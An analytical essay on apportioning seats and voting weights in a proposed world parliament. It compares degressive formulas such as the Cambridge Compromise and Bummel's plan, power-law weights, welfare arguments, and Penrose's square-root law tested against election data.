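*Mathematical aspects of degressive proportionality* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2011) traces the idea to debates about income tax. Under a progressive tax, people who earn more keep more, but a smaller fraction of their income. Similarly, a larger state has more seats but fewer per inhabitant.

In 2007 a resolution of the European Parliament turned this into two conditions. If a smaller state has p people and s seats, and a larger state has P people and S seats, then

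1. s ≤ S, and
2. p/s < P/S.

The first condition means that a smaller state never has more seats than a larger one, and the second means that each of the larger state's seats represents more people. Economists often replace "<" with "≤" in the second condition, so both extremes qualify: strict proportionality and equal votes for every state.

Because seats are whole numbers, the second condition can be impossible to meet. Suppose three states with 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 million people share ten seats. Ten is not divisible by three, so one state must have more seats than another. If the largest gets four and the others three each, the largest has 2.55 million people per seat and the smallest has 3.33 million, but the condition requires the larger state to have more people per seat. In general, a state with s + 1 seats has more people per seat than a state with s seats only if its population is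 more than (s + 1)/s times as large. States of similar size would therefore all need the same number of seats, and the total may not allow it.

### The Cambridge Compromise

The rounding problem came up in practice in 2011. The European Parliament's constitutional affairs committee asked a group of mathematicians for a formula that would end the bargaining over seats. Seven mathematicians and a political scientist met in Cambridge that January. Grimmett (2011), who directed the meeting, describes the result and what politicians did with it in *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise*.

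The Treaty of Lisbon guaranteed each of the 27 member states of the time at least six seats, allowed none more than 96, and limited the parliament to 751. The group proposed to give every state five *base seats* and to share out the rest by population. For a state with p people, the formula is

seats = min(5 + p/d, 96), rounded up.

Here d is the number of people per additional seat. As in Webster's method, one raises or lowers d until the total number of seats is right. With 2011 populations, d was 819,000.

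Malta, the smallest state, had 412,970 people and a share of 5.50, which was rounded up to six seats. Germany would have had 105 seats at this divisor but was capped at 96. Portugal had a share of 17.99 and got 18 seats, while slightly larger Belgium had 18.24 and got 19. Belgium therefore had about 570,500 people per seat and Portugal about 591,000, which violates the second condition. France and the United Kingdom had the same problem. In both pairs the ratios were in the right order before rounding, so the group recommended that the second condition apply only to the unrounded shares.

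A base of six with ordinary rounding would also have given every state at least six seats. The group rejected it because Malta would have gained a seventh seat if its population had grown by only 8,000. It also considered curved formulas, which can fit existing allocations more closely, but found them arbitrary and hard to explain to citizens. The base-plus-population formula is simple to interpret, since every state gets the same base as an equal member and the remaining seats are distributed by population so that citizens count equally.

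The committee did not adopt the Cambridge formula. France would have gone from 74 seats to 85, while Portugal, Hungary and the Czech Republic would each have dropped from 22 to 18. Members from several medium-sized countries would not accept this, and the committee received 138 amendments. In April 2011 it voted instead to discuss with national governments whether some formula was possible. Grimmett concludes that only political bargaining could preserve the extra seats of the medium-sized states, because most formulas approach the Cambridge one as the number of member states grows.

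Agreeing on a formula should be easier for a new world parliament because it would have no sitting members to lose their seats. But governments can calculate their allocations before they sign a treaty, and a formula that no one considers unfair in principle can still fail because of four lost seats.

### Two seats for every country

Bummel's 2018 plan, *A Renewed World Organization for the 21st Century*, applies the same method to a world parliament of up to 800 delegates. Every country would get two seats, usually one for the ruling party and one for the leading opposition party. These account for 386 seats, and the other 414 would be shared out by population, with no cap for the largest states.

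With a world population of 8,300 million, each of the 414 seats stands for about 20.05 million people. India's share is therefore

2 + 1,476.6/20.05 ≈ 75.6.

| Country | Seats before rounding | Seats | Share of 800 seats | People per seat | Seats if strictly proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75.6 | 76 | 9.5% | 19.4 million | 142 |
| China | 72.5 | 73 | 9.1% | 19.4 million | 136 |
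| United States | 19.4 | 19 | 2.4% | 18.4 million | 34 |
| Nigeria | 14.1 | 14 | 1.8% | 17.3 million | 23 |
| France | 5.3 | 5 | 0.6% | 13.4 million | 6 |
| Tuvalu | 2.0 | 2 | 0.25% | 4,700 | 0 |

China's share is nearly 73 seats if only people in the 193 member states are counted. On the world total, which includes people outside those states, it is a little under 72.5 and would round down to 72. (Leaving those people out also brings the United States to the edge of a 20th seat.) With only 72 seats, China would have 19.6 million people per seat, slightly more than India, and the two largest countries in the world would break the second condition. Bummel's own figures still put China ahead of India, with 10.63% against 9.25%, apparently because they are based on older population data.

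Any formula of this kind gives each state a weighted average of an equal share of the seats and a share proportional to its population. Base seats make up 48% of Bummel's 800, so India's 9.5% of the seats is 48% of an equal share (0.52%) plus 52% of its share of the world's people (17.8%). In the Cambridge Compromise, base seats were only 18% of the total. Bummel's two base seats per state tilt the assembly much further towards equality of states than the Cambridge Compromise's five, because the world has so many more states. The Cambridge group discussed limiting the seats guaranteed to states as a minimum to, say, 25% of the total. In a world parliament of 800, that would allow one base seat each, and India would have about 109 seats.

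The plan largely resolves the concern that a few very populous countries would dominate. The seven most populous countries would have about 226 seats, compared with about 409 under strict proportionality. India and China would have 149 between them, far short of the 267 needed to block a two-thirds decision. The 129 least populous members, with less than 9% of the world's people, would have about 290, enough to block one.

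Bummel's reason for the two seats does not fully justify his formula. A country needs two delegates if both its government and its opposition are to have a voice. India does not need two extra seats for this, because its 142 would be more than enough. A guaranteed minimum of two would meet the aim by adding seats only for countries whose proportional share is too small, and India would keep roughly 105 seats. The seats that India would lose by falling from 105 to 76 would go mainly to countries with roughly 10 to 90 million people. The guaranteed minimum would already give these countries seats for both sides, so pluralism is not a reason to give them more.

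The 2018 plan grew out of a 2009 study that compared four ways of dividing the seats, summarised in the Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009). The four assemblies had between 675 and 809 members, with at least two from every country. Two of the models relied mainly on population, and the other two also counted a country's share of the UN budget. According to Słomczyński and Życzkowski, the study's 2010 edition included both a base-plus-population formula and one that used square roots. The proposed degressive models give widely different results. Across them, the Campaign puts China's share of seats at between 3% and 10% and India's at between 2.8% and 9%.

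Bummel also addressed the worry that authoritarian governments would control the assembly. Using ratings from the American organisation Freedom House, he calculated that delegates from electoral democracies would hold between 56.9% and 67.1% of the seats. The ratings are more than 15 years old. It is also unclear how much the formulas contributed to these majorities, since strict proportionality would give more seats to India as well as to China.

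### A single exponent

Instead of adding base seats, an assembly can raise each population to a power and share out the votes in proportion to the result:

weight ∝ p^γ, with γ between 0 and 1.

At γ = 1 the weights are proportional to population, and at γ = 0 every state has the same weight. In between, a state with 1% more people has about γ% more weight. The table sets India's weight at 100 in every column and adds Bummel's plan, before rounding, for comparison.

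| Country | γ = 1 | γ = 0.75 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0 | Bummel's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| China | 96 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 96 |
| United States | 24 | 34 | 49 | 100 | 26 |
| Nigeria | 16 | 26 | 41 | 100 | 19 |
| France | 4.5 | 9.8 | 21 | 100 | 7.1 |
| Tuvalu | 0.0006 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 100 | 2.6 |

Base seats help the very smallest states most and hardly affect the ratios between large ones, whereas an exponent below 1 also gives medium-sized countries more weight. France has 7% of India's weight in Bummel's plan and 21% at γ = 0.5. Tuvalu has about ten times as much weight in Bummel's plan as at γ = 0.5. The same issue arose in the European dispute over the Cambridge Compromise. Critics called the compromise "not enough degressively proportional", and medium-sized countries had the most to lose from it.

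Słomczyński and Życzkowski explain the difference by plotting seats against population on logarithmic axes, where the two conditions require the curve's slope to lie between 0 and 1 everywhere. The slope of a power formula is its exponent, γ, which is the same for all states. The slope of Bummel's formula is practically 0 at Tuvalu, about 0.6 at France and 0.97 at India, so it gives the smallest states almost equal numbers of seats and the largest states seats almost in proportion to their populations. No single exponent can match this pattern. A power formula that gave Tuvalu two seats and India 76 would need γ ≈ 0.3, and it would give France about 30 seats instead of five.

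A power formula also leaves the smallest states with fractions of a seat. Even at γ = 0.5, Tuvalu's share of 800 seats would be less than half a seat. An assembly with whole seats would therefore also need a minimum, or it could combine base seats with a power of population. Słomczyński and Życzkowski tried such a combination for the European Parliament and found exponents between about 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the rounding method. By their count, the treaty's limits allowed only about 50 of the 751 seats to depart from a linear allocation, which left little room for a more curved formula. A world parliament could set its own limits, so it would have a much wider choice of exponents. Probability theory provides a separate justification for 0.5, but degressivity alone gives no reason to prefer that value.

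Clark and Sohn's plan for a reformed General Assembly used a cruder device, sorting countries into population tiers and giving every country in a tier the same number of representatives. *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, by Baratta, describes these representatives as elected by the people and voting as individuals, without instructions from governments. Tiers spare an assembly arguments over single seats after every census, but they concentrate the arguments at the thresholds. If countries with 20 to 50 million people get eight seats and those with 50 to 100 million get 12, a country of 49 million has 6.1 million people per seat and a country of 51 million has 4.25 million. That breaks the second condition by a wide margin and would give the first country good reason to dispute its census count.

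### Protection and bargaining

One reason to favour small states is that they are permanent minorities that would otherwise lose every vote. Bummel's plan partly addresses this concern, because the 129 least populous members could together block a two-thirds decision, though they could not pass anything on their own. It is less clear that the plan gives blocking power to the right states. The 129 include rich and poor states from every continent, which would seldom want to block the same thing, and Tuvalu alone would have only two votes in 800. India and China could not block such a decision even together, although they have about four times as many people as the 129 combined.

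Extra seats for small states also do not protect minorities inside large ones. A religious minority in India may have more members than most countries have inhabitants, and it would lose delegates along with the rest of India. Country size is therefore a poor way to identify groups that need protection from being repeatedly outvoted.

A more modest and probably more realistic argument is that extra seats for smaller states would make it easier for states to agree on a world parliament. The states that must approve it have equal votes in the General Assembly. Under any base-plus-population formula, the 150 or so states with below-average populations would have a larger share of seats than under strict proportionality, and the others would have a larger share than they have of General Assembly votes. Bummel presents his distribution as a compromise that both groups should be able to accept.

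That may well be true, and it is a reason to expect the compromise, but it doesn't show that the compromise is fair. Small states can demand extra seats because the General Assembly already gives them extra votes for their population. Someone who thinks those votes are unjust can accept the deal to get a parliament at all, and still want the treaty to require a later review. Without a required review, the deal would be hard to undo. In Europe, fundamentally changing the seat allocation required unanimity, so every state that gained from the existing allocation could veto a change.

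Bummel's plan would compensate small states twice, because binding laws would also need the consent of a General Assembly in which each state has an equal vote. He replies that many votes in that chamber would have additional requirements, for example that states paying a large part of the budget agree. This partly answers the objection for financial decisions. On other decisions, small states would have equal votes in one chamber and nearly half-equal votes in the other, which gives them much more than a compromise between the two principles would.

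### Whether winning has diminishing value

*Optimal Apportionment* (Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues, 2012) defends degressive weights without appealing to states. It looks for the weights that would make individuals best off in total over a long series of yes-or-no decisions.

Their argument starts from the frequency q with which decisions go a person's way and the value ψ(q) of that frequency to her. The key assumption is that ψ is *concave*, meaning that each further success adds less than the one before. Someone who wins 90 decisions in 100 gains less from winning one more than someone who wins 50.

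An invented example shows how this favours small countries. Country A has 55 million people, and five other countries have 9 million each. Everyone in a country agrees, and each country is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, independently of the others. If votes are weighted by population, A has a majority and always wins. The others get their way half the time, when they happen to agree with A. If A instead has four votes and each of the others has one, A loses only when all five oppose it, which happens on average once in 32 decisions.

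| | Weights by population | Four votes for A, one for each other country |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in A | 100% | 96.9% |
| Success rate elsewhere | 50% | 53.1% |
| Total welfare if ψ(q) = q | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| Total welfare if ψ(q) = √q | 86.8 | 86.9 |

If every success is worth the same, the change does more harm than good, because A has more people than the other states combined. With the square root, which is concave, the gain to the 45 million outweighs the loss to the 55 million. But this result is sensitive to population sizes. If A had 60 million people and the others 8 million each, the loss would outweigh the gain even with the square root.

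In the full model, people follow their country's prevailing opinion with some probability above one half, and opinions in different countries are independent. Neither answer is likelier than the other in advance, and everyone has the same ψ. Koriyama and colleagues prove that the best rule is then a simple majority of weighted votes, with each country's weight proportional to

n × ψ′(q),

where n is its population and ψ′(q) is the value of slightly more success to people who already succeed at rate q. People in larger countries succeed at least as often, so ψ′(q) is no higher for them and their country gets no more weight per person. If ψ is a straight line, the best weights are proportional to population. If only the worst-off person counts, every country should have the same weight. The result also holds whether a country casts all its votes as a bloc or its delegates split in the same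 proportions as opinion at home.

Koriyama and colleagues justify a concave ψ with the standard economic assumption that people value each additional dollar less the more they have. If each successful decision is worth a dollar, ψ is then concave. A planner who dislikes inequality would also choose a concave ψ. There are exceptions. For example, a series of votes on military sanctions may be worth little unless one side wins most of them. Koriyama and colleagues suggest treating such linked votes as one decision, which seems reasonable, though a parliament may not always know in advance which votes are linked.

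Even if the model is right, it cannot justify anything like Bummel's treatment of the smallest states. Weight per person is proportional to ψ′(q), and under a weighted majority rule everyone's success rate lies between 1/2 and 1. So one person's vote can never count for more than ψ′(1/2)/ψ′(1) times another's. This limit is √2, or about 1.4, for ψ(q) = √q, and 2 for a logarithm. In Bummel's plan a Nigerian has about 1.1 times the weight of an Indian, which is well within both limits, and a French person has about 1.45 times, which is near the √2 limit. A Tuvaluan has about 4,150 times an Indian's weight. That would be justified only if a further success for someone who wins half the time were worth at least 4,150 times as much as one for someone who always wins. If ψ′(q) has the form q^(−k), k must be at least 12, and a planner with such a function would care about little except the worst-off.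 The campaign describes small states as having "slightly higher representation", which is accurate for Nigeria but not for Tuvalu.

The same limit counts against the square-root weights in the earlier table. At γ = 0.5, a French person has 4.7 times the voting weight of an Indian, more than either the square root or the logarithm would allow. Koriyama and colleagues therefore provide a reason to depart from proportionality, but probably not by much. Tuvalu's two seats need a different justification, such as the value of having every country represented.

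Defenders of equal votes can reject the premise that a vote's weight should depend on how much the voter would enjoy winning. Most people think of a vote as a mark of equal standing. Within a country, nobody suggests that votes for a party that usually wins should count for less, although ψ would be just as concave for its supporters. Koriyama and colleagues could answer that their weights apply to countries and do not change anyone's vote at home. But a citizen of India would still have less influence on the world parliament because her compatriots tend to get their way. This would hold even for an Indian who nearly always loses, because the model assumes that people in the same country succeed equally often.

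Welfare arguments can also support equal votes. In *One Man, One Vote*, Pancs and Sharma (2025) offer welfare-based justifications for the American rule that electoral districts must have equal populations. They assume that a partisan draws the districts, and the rule limits what that person can do. Nobody drew national borders to win votes in a world parliament, but under a degressive formula those borders would still affect the votes.

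### What changes when a border moves

Koriyama and colleagues warn that correlation between countries would invalidate their result. If several countries always agreed with one another, they would count in the model as a single large country, which should have less weight per person than its parts would have separately. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that opinions are independent across borders but not within them.

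The difficulty is not specific to their model. Słomczyński and Życzkowski prove that under any degressive formula, before rounding, countries can never gain seats by merging or lose them by splitting. The proof takes two lines. Let A(x) be the number of seats for a population of x, and let two countries with populations a and b merge. The merged country is larger than either part, so it has no more seats per person than either of them:

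A(a + b)/(a + b) ≤ A(a)/a and A(a + b)/(a + b) ≤ A(b)/b.

Multiplying the first inequality by a and the second by b, and adding them, gives

A(a + b) ≤ A(a) + A(b).

How much a country gains by splitting depends on the formula. If every country gets a fixed number of base seats, each additional country adds another set. If weight is proportional to population raised to the power γ, a country that splits into n equal parts multiplies its combined weight by n^(1−γ). At γ = 0.5, four equal parts together have twice the weight of the original country.

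The European Union (EU) and India show the effect on a large scale. The EU's 27 member states together have about 450 million people, less than a third of India's population. The table does not account for redistributing the seats that a merger would free.

| Formula | EU as 27 countries | EU as one country | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 seats, strictly proportional | 43 | 43 | 142 |
| 800 seats, one base seat each | 60 | 34 | 109 |
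| 800 seats, two base seats each (Bummel) | 76 | 24 | 76 |
| Weight at γ = 0.5 (square root of population) | 91,200 | 21,200 | 38,400 |

Under Bummel's plan, the EU has as many seats as India, so an average EU resident has 3.3 times the weight of an average Indian. At γ = 0.5, the EU has 2.4 times India's total weight and nearly eight times its weight per person. Most of this advantage comes from counting the EU's member states separately. If the EU were a single country, it would have about a third of India's seats under Bummel's plan and just over half of India's weight at γ = 0.5.

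Conversely, if India broke up into 28 countries, one for each of its states, they would together have about 120 of Bummel's 800 seats, even after the assembly had set aside base seats for them. The same people would have 44 more delegates than they had as one country.

One reply is that borders matter morally because countries such as France and Germany have their own parliaments, parties and public debates, and each contributes something that might be lost in a larger union. This is a fair point about Europe, but India's states also have elected legislatures, regional parties and their own languages. If distinct political communities deserve extra representation, Tamil Nadu has a claim similar to Portugal's, and no formula based on UN membership can recognise it.

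If the countries in a union make laws jointly, the assembly could instead count them as one member, at least in part. Bummel allows groups of countries to fill their seats from a regional body such as the European Parliament, but this does not change how many seats they have. Counting the EU as one member would take about 52 seats from it and penalise the cross-border cooperation that supporters of a world parliament want to encourage. African or Latin American countries considering a similar union would have a reason to avoid it or keep it informal.

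The campaign usually answers that delegates would vote individually. Italian socialists and Polish conservatives would rarely vote together, so the EU's 76 delegates would not vote as a bloc. India's delegates would presumably split as well. If splitting makes national totals unimportant, it equally weakens the complaint about Europe and the case for giving small states extra seats. Some votes would also follow regional interests, for instance on farm trade or on who pays for climate damage, and there it would matter that the EU and India had 76 seats each.

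The main problem with the formula is that it ties votes to borders that wars, empires and negotiations drew for other reasons. No government is likely to break up a country to win two more seats. A smaller base would reduce the effect of borders but not eliminate it. With one base seat per country, the EU would have 55% as many seats as India, compared with 100% under Bummel's plan and 30% under strict proportionality. Tuvalu would still have a delegate.

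## Weighting votes by the square root of population

In 1946 the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose concluded that each country's votes in a world assembly should be proportional to the square root of its population, so a country with a hundred times as many people as another would get ten times as many votes. This is the power formula with γ = 0.5. Penrose wanted every citizen in the world to have the same chance of changing the outcome, and he derived the square root from that aim and some assumptions about how people vote, rather than choosing it as a compromise between large and small states.

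### How Penrose derived the rule

In Penrose's model, the citizens of each country vote yes or no on a proposal, and their delegation then casts all its votes for the side that won at home. A citizen therefore changes the final result only if her vote decides the national result and her delegation's votes decide the result in the assembly.

Take a country with n citizens, where n is odd, and let everyone else toss a fair coin. Her vote is decisive if the other n − 1 citizens split evenly, and the chance of that is

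C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

For large n, Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for factorials, simplifies this to

√(2/(πn)).

A citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote falls in proportion to the square root of the country's population. If n citizens vote by coin toss, the number of yes votes usually lands within a range roughly √n wide, and an even split is one value in that range. Quadrupling the population doubles the width of the range and so halves each citizen's chance. The chance is about 1 in 48,000 for an Indian and 1 in 120 for a Tuvaluan. India has 157,700 times as many people as Tuvalu, but the two chances differ only by a factor of 397, the square root of 157,700.

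If P is the probability that the delegation decides the result in the assembly, a citizen's power in the world body is

√(2/(πn)) × P.

For this to be the same in every country, P has to be proportional to √n. This is Penrose's square-root law.

The law implies that proportional votes favour citizens of large countries. If each delegation's power were proportional to its country's population, an Indian citizen would have 397 times as much power as a Tuvaluan, and the ratio would be reversed if all delegations had equal power, as in the General Assembly.

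Giving states votes in proportion to their populations can give a large state more than its share of power. *Alpha Proportionality and Penrose Square Root Law* (Dniestrzański, 2016) gives an example with three states, which have populations of three, one and one, and whose representatives have votes in the same ratio. The largest state has 60% of the people, but it always wins because it has three of the five votes. Any two of its citizens who agree can therefore decide every question, while the citizens of the other two states can never affect the outcome.

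Another argument for the square root is based on the number of people whose side loses. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, imagine a union of two states with 36 million and 4 million citizens. In the large state, 19 million people favour a proposal and 17 million oppose it. Everyone in the small state opposes it. If votes are proportional to population, the proposal passes by 36 to 4, although 21 million of the 40 million citizens oppose it. The large state's delegation casts all 36 of its votes in favour, even though supporters there outnumber opponents by only 2 million.

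This suggests that a delegation's weight should reflect the average margin by which the majority wins in its home country. If each of n citizens votes independently and is equally likely to choose either side, that margin is about √(2n/π), which is again proportional to √n. Square-root weights with a quota of one half then minimize the average number of misrepresented citizens.

### Choosing the quota

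Penrose's law specifies how much power each delegation should have, but a treaty can set only voting weights and a quota, and a member's power can differ greatly from its weight. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had a quarter of West Germany's votes but no power in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Życzkowski and Słomczyński recount that West Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and that a decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Because all the other members had even numbers of votes, they could never total exactly 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

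Square-root weights can have the same problem. In Dniestrzański's example, they would be about 1.73, 1 and 1, giving all three states equal power.

This problem shrinks as the number of members grows. The simulations in *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2005) support Penrose's conjecture that power approaches weight in large assemblies when the quota is 50%, but not when it is higher. In *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012) looked for the quota at which power and weight match most closely.

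Their result is easiest to understand from the bell curve. If every delegation tosses a coin, the share of votes in favour follows roughly a normal distribution around one half, with a standard deviation of

σ = ½ √(Σwᵢ²),

where wᵢ is each delegation's share of the votes. A delegation with share w is decisive when the others' yes votes fall just short of the quota, by no more than w. Where the bell curve is practically a straight line, the chance of this is proportional to w. Where it bends, large delegations get more or less than their proportional share of power. The curve is straightest one standard deviation from its centre, so the best quota is ½ + σ. With square-root weights, this becomes

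q = ½ (1 + √(Σnᵢ) / Σ√nᵢ).

This quota depends on every country's population and would change with each census. Życzkowski and Słomczyński therefore averaged it over random population distributions and got a simpler formula that needs only the number of members, M:

q ≈ ½ + 1/√(πM).

For 193 members, the simple formula gives a quota of 54.1%. Actual 2026 populations give 55.5%, because they are more unequal than random ones are on average. The table uses the normal approximation to estimate how different quotas affect India.

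| Quota | India's power per vote (Tuvalu's = 1) | Chance that a proposal passes if all delegations toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 1.06 | 50% |
| 54.1% | 1.03 | 23% |
| 55.5% | 1.00 | 16% |
| Two-thirds | 0.56 | about 0.1% |

At 55.5%, an Indian and a Tuvaluan would each have about a 1 in 235,000 chance of changing the world result. The simple formula comes close enough, and even a simple majority would do fairly well. A two-thirds rule would not. It would cut India's power per vote to little more than half of Tuvalu's, so a treaty that combined square-root weights with the General Assembly's rule for important questions would lose much of the equality that the weights were meant to create. (The last column matters less, because real proposals have sponsors who look for support before the vote.)

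Rounding the weights can also shift the best quota. Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, constructed an example with four countries in which rounding the weights from four decimal places to three moved the best quota from about 55% to between 65% and 70% and doubled the mismatch between power and weight. With 193 members, small changes in the weights should matter much less, but rounding to a tenth of a percent would leave Tuvalu with no votes.

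*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives some experimental support for measuring a delegation's power in this way. People who controlled blocks of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms, in a setting meant to remove other political influences. Two standard power indices matched the power of the blocks, but the blocks' shares of the votes did not. These results concern bargaining between blocks, not whether citizens vote as if by tossing a coin.

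### Shares for the reference countries

By Worldometer's 2026 figures, the square roots of the 193 members' populations add up to about 832,000. Each country's share of the votes is the square root of its own population divided by this total. India's share is 38,430 / 832,000, or 4.6%.

| Country | Chance that one citizen decides the national vote | Square root of population | Share of votes | Share of world population |
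|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 in 48,000 | 38,430 | 4.6% | 17.8% |
| China | 1 in 47,000 | 37,590 | 4.5% | 17.0% |
| United States | 1 in 23,000 | 18,680 | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Nigeria | 1 in 19,500 | 15,570 | 1.9% | 2.9% |
| France | 1 in 10,300 | 8,190 | 0.98% | 0.81% |
| Tuvalu | 1 in 120 | 97 | 0.012% | 0.0001% |

India and China would together have about 9% of the votes, and the seven most populous countries about 19%. The 129 least populous members would have 31%, slightly too little to block a decision that requires a two-thirds majority. Only 16 countries, those with more than about 100 million people, would have a smaller share of the votes than of the world's population.

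The General Assembly might also be more likely to approve square-root weights than most alternatives. About 70 members, those with more than roughly 19 million people, would have a larger share of the votes than they do now, compared with about three dozen under strict proportionality or a base-plus-population formula. But 70 is still far short of two-thirds of the membership, so many states that would not gain voting share would have to support the change for other reasons.

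### Proposals for the UN and the EU

Penrose had the new United Nations in mind. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) quotes his conclusion that a nation of 400 million people should have ten times as many votes "(or members)" in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. His papers, catalogued in Wellcome Collection's *Statistics of Elections*, include "Equitable voting in the United Nations".

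The International Network for a UN Second Assembly campaigned for a people's chamber at the UN, and in 1987 it proposed the square-root method for that chamber. It argued that the method was more than a pragmatic compromise, because Penrose had shown that it gave every voter in the world equal influence. The UN never created the chamber.

The rule came closer to adoption in the EU. In the Council of the EU, ministers vote on behalf of their countries and cannot split their votes, which fits Penrose's model. Życzkowski and Słomczyński proposed square-root weights with a quota of 62% for the 25 member states of 2004.

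The press named the plan the Jagiellonian Compromise after its designers' university. Sweden had suggested a similar plan in 2000. The table compares the plan with the Treaty of Nice, which then set the Council's voting rules, and with the EU's draft constitution, which required a majority of states with 60% of the population.

| Country | Share of EU population | Power under Nice | Power under the draft constitution | Weight under the compromise | Power under the compromise |
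|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.19% | 8.56% | 13.36% | 10.37% | 10.36% |
| Poland | 8.42% | 8.12% | 6.74% | 7.05% | 7.06% |
| Netherlands | 3.57% | 4.23% | 3.65% | 4.59% | 4.59% |
| Malta | 0.09% | 1.00% | 1.64% | 0.72% | 0.72% |

The last two columns are nearly identical because the 62% quota was chosen to make them so. Kurth reports that Poland's government proposed the scheme in the 2007 treaty negotiations. The other governments did not accept it. The Treaty of Lisbon instead requires the support of 55% of the states, representing 65% of the population, and the Council has used this rule since 2014.

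National interests probably explain much of this. Germany would have had three percentage points less power under the compromise than under the draft constitution, while Poland would have had slightly more. The square root is also hard to explain to voters, as Życzkowski and Słomczyński acknowledge, whereas counts of states and people are easy to understand. Neither reason shows that Penrose was wrong, but election data pose a more serious challenge to his assumptions.

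### Whether people vote like tossed coins

If each of India's 1.48 billion people voted by tossing a coin, the average gap between yes and no would be about 30,700 votes, and nearly every national vote would split around 50.001% to 49.999%. In Tuvalu the average gap would be 77 votes, or 0.8% of the population. The square-root law depends on votes being far closer, in percentage terms, in large countries than in small ones.

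Gelman and colleagues tested this prediction. They plotted the winning margin, as a share of the vote, against the number of voters n, and fitted a curve of the form

margin = c × n^α.

If people vote independently at even odds, α should be −0.5. If the size of the electorate makes no difference, α should be 0. In US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, with each state as a separate contest, the best fit was −0.16. The analysis also covered both chambers of US state legislatures, the US House of Representatives from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate, and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall it was around −0.1.

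They also estimated the chance of a decisive vote more directly, using forecasts of US presidential elections between 1952 and 1992. States have electoral votes roughly in proportion to population and nearly always cast them as a bloc, so by Penrose's reasoning voters in large states should have more power. In the forecasts, a voter's chance of deciding the election had almost no relation to the size of their state.

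This happens because voters' choices are correlated. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole state or country, and a larger electorate does not average the shift away. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it varies more than that.

Gelman and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. They adjusted each year's results so that the parties tied nationally, then shuffled the 435 congressional districts at random among the states. This removed national, regional and state swings but left the districts intact. The best-fitting α became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that Penrose's model predicts. The model works when the parts of a country vote independently, which they did not do in the real elections.

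An α of −0.1 means that a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote is proportional to n^(−0.9), so fair weights would be proportional to n^0.9. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend this exponent because simple proportionality is close to it and easier to explain. The choice between exponents of 0.5 and 0.9 makes a large difference for a world assembly.

| Country | Square root (γ = 0.5) | γ = 0.9 | Proportional (γ = 1) |
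|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4.6% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| China | 4.5% | 13.9% | 17.0% |
| United States | 2.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Nigeria | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| France | 0.98% | 0.90% | 0.81% |
| Tuvalu | 0.012% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |

The exact exponent is uncertain because most of the contests in the data were American and none of the electorates was close to India's in size. But contests elsewhere would have to follow a very different pattern to bring the exponent down to 0.5.

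Defenders of the square root reply that a constitution should not depend on how people happen to vote. Kurth points out that if past elections determined the weights, voters could change their future weight by how they voted. Voting patterns also change. General elections had changed all 27 EU governments at least once since January 1997, which Kurth takes as a sign that European elections may be closer than those in large US states.

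The concern about using past elections applies to weights that depend on each country's own results. Gelman and colleagues do not propose such weights, and they note that nobody wants to give Utah extra electoral votes because its elections are lopsided. They ask only that a general rule be right on average. Raising every country's population to the same power meets that standard without letting any electorate manipulate its own weight. Frequent changes of government in all countries would not justify the square root either, because the square root law requires elections to be closer in large countries than in small ones.

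A more philosophical defence is that each voter is free to choose either way, so a neutral designer should count every combination of votes as equally likely. But a designer can treat all voters alike without making that assumption. One who knows nothing about Indian opinion could instead assume that every level of support for a proposal, from 0% to 100%, is equally likely. Every possible number of yes votes is then equally likely, so the chance of an even split among the other citizens is exactly 1/n. This is 1 in 1.48 billion for an Indian and 1 in 9,362 for a Tuvaluan, which makes fair weights proportional to population. Penrose's approach assumes that support is always 50% apart from chance, which is a strong assumption when the designer knows nothing about the country.

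### How shared opinion changes the weights

*On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch 2007) shows that fair weights depend on how voters' opinions are correlated. Kirsch defines weights as fair if they keep the vote in the council of delegations as close as possible, on average, to the total vote of all citizens. If opinions in different countries are independent, each delegation's weight should equal the average margin of its national vote. If citizens within a country also vote independently, as if by tossing coins, that margin is roughly proportional to the square root of the country's population.

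Kirsch then adds a shared national opinion, Z, which differs from proposal to proposal and lies between −1 and 1. Each citizen votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2. At Z = 0 everyone tosses a fair coin, and at Z = 1 everyone votes yes. A common religion, an economic interest or pressure from a powerful group could all produce such an opinion. The average margin is now approximately

n × (average size of Z, ignoring its sign),

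with an error of at most √n. If Z is typically as large in big countries as in small ones, fair weights are proportional to population. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) reaches the same conclusion for this model.

In a large country, even a very weak shared opinion produces a much larger margin than chance does. If the average size of Z is 0.01, the typical split is 50.5% to 49.5%. In India this produces a margin of about 14.8 million votes, hundreds of times the 30,700 that coin tosses would produce. In Tuvalu it produces a margin of 94 votes, about the same as chance. The square root can therefore be roughly right for a village or a very small state but badly wrong for India.

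Larger countries may be more diverse, so their shared opinions may be weaker. If Z shrinks as population grows, Kirsch's model can give any exponent between 0.5 and 1. It matches the exponent of 0.9 from the election data if Z shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.1), but it gives the square root only if Z shrinks about as fast as 1/√n. The typical national lean in India would then have to be 397 times weaker than in Tuvalu.

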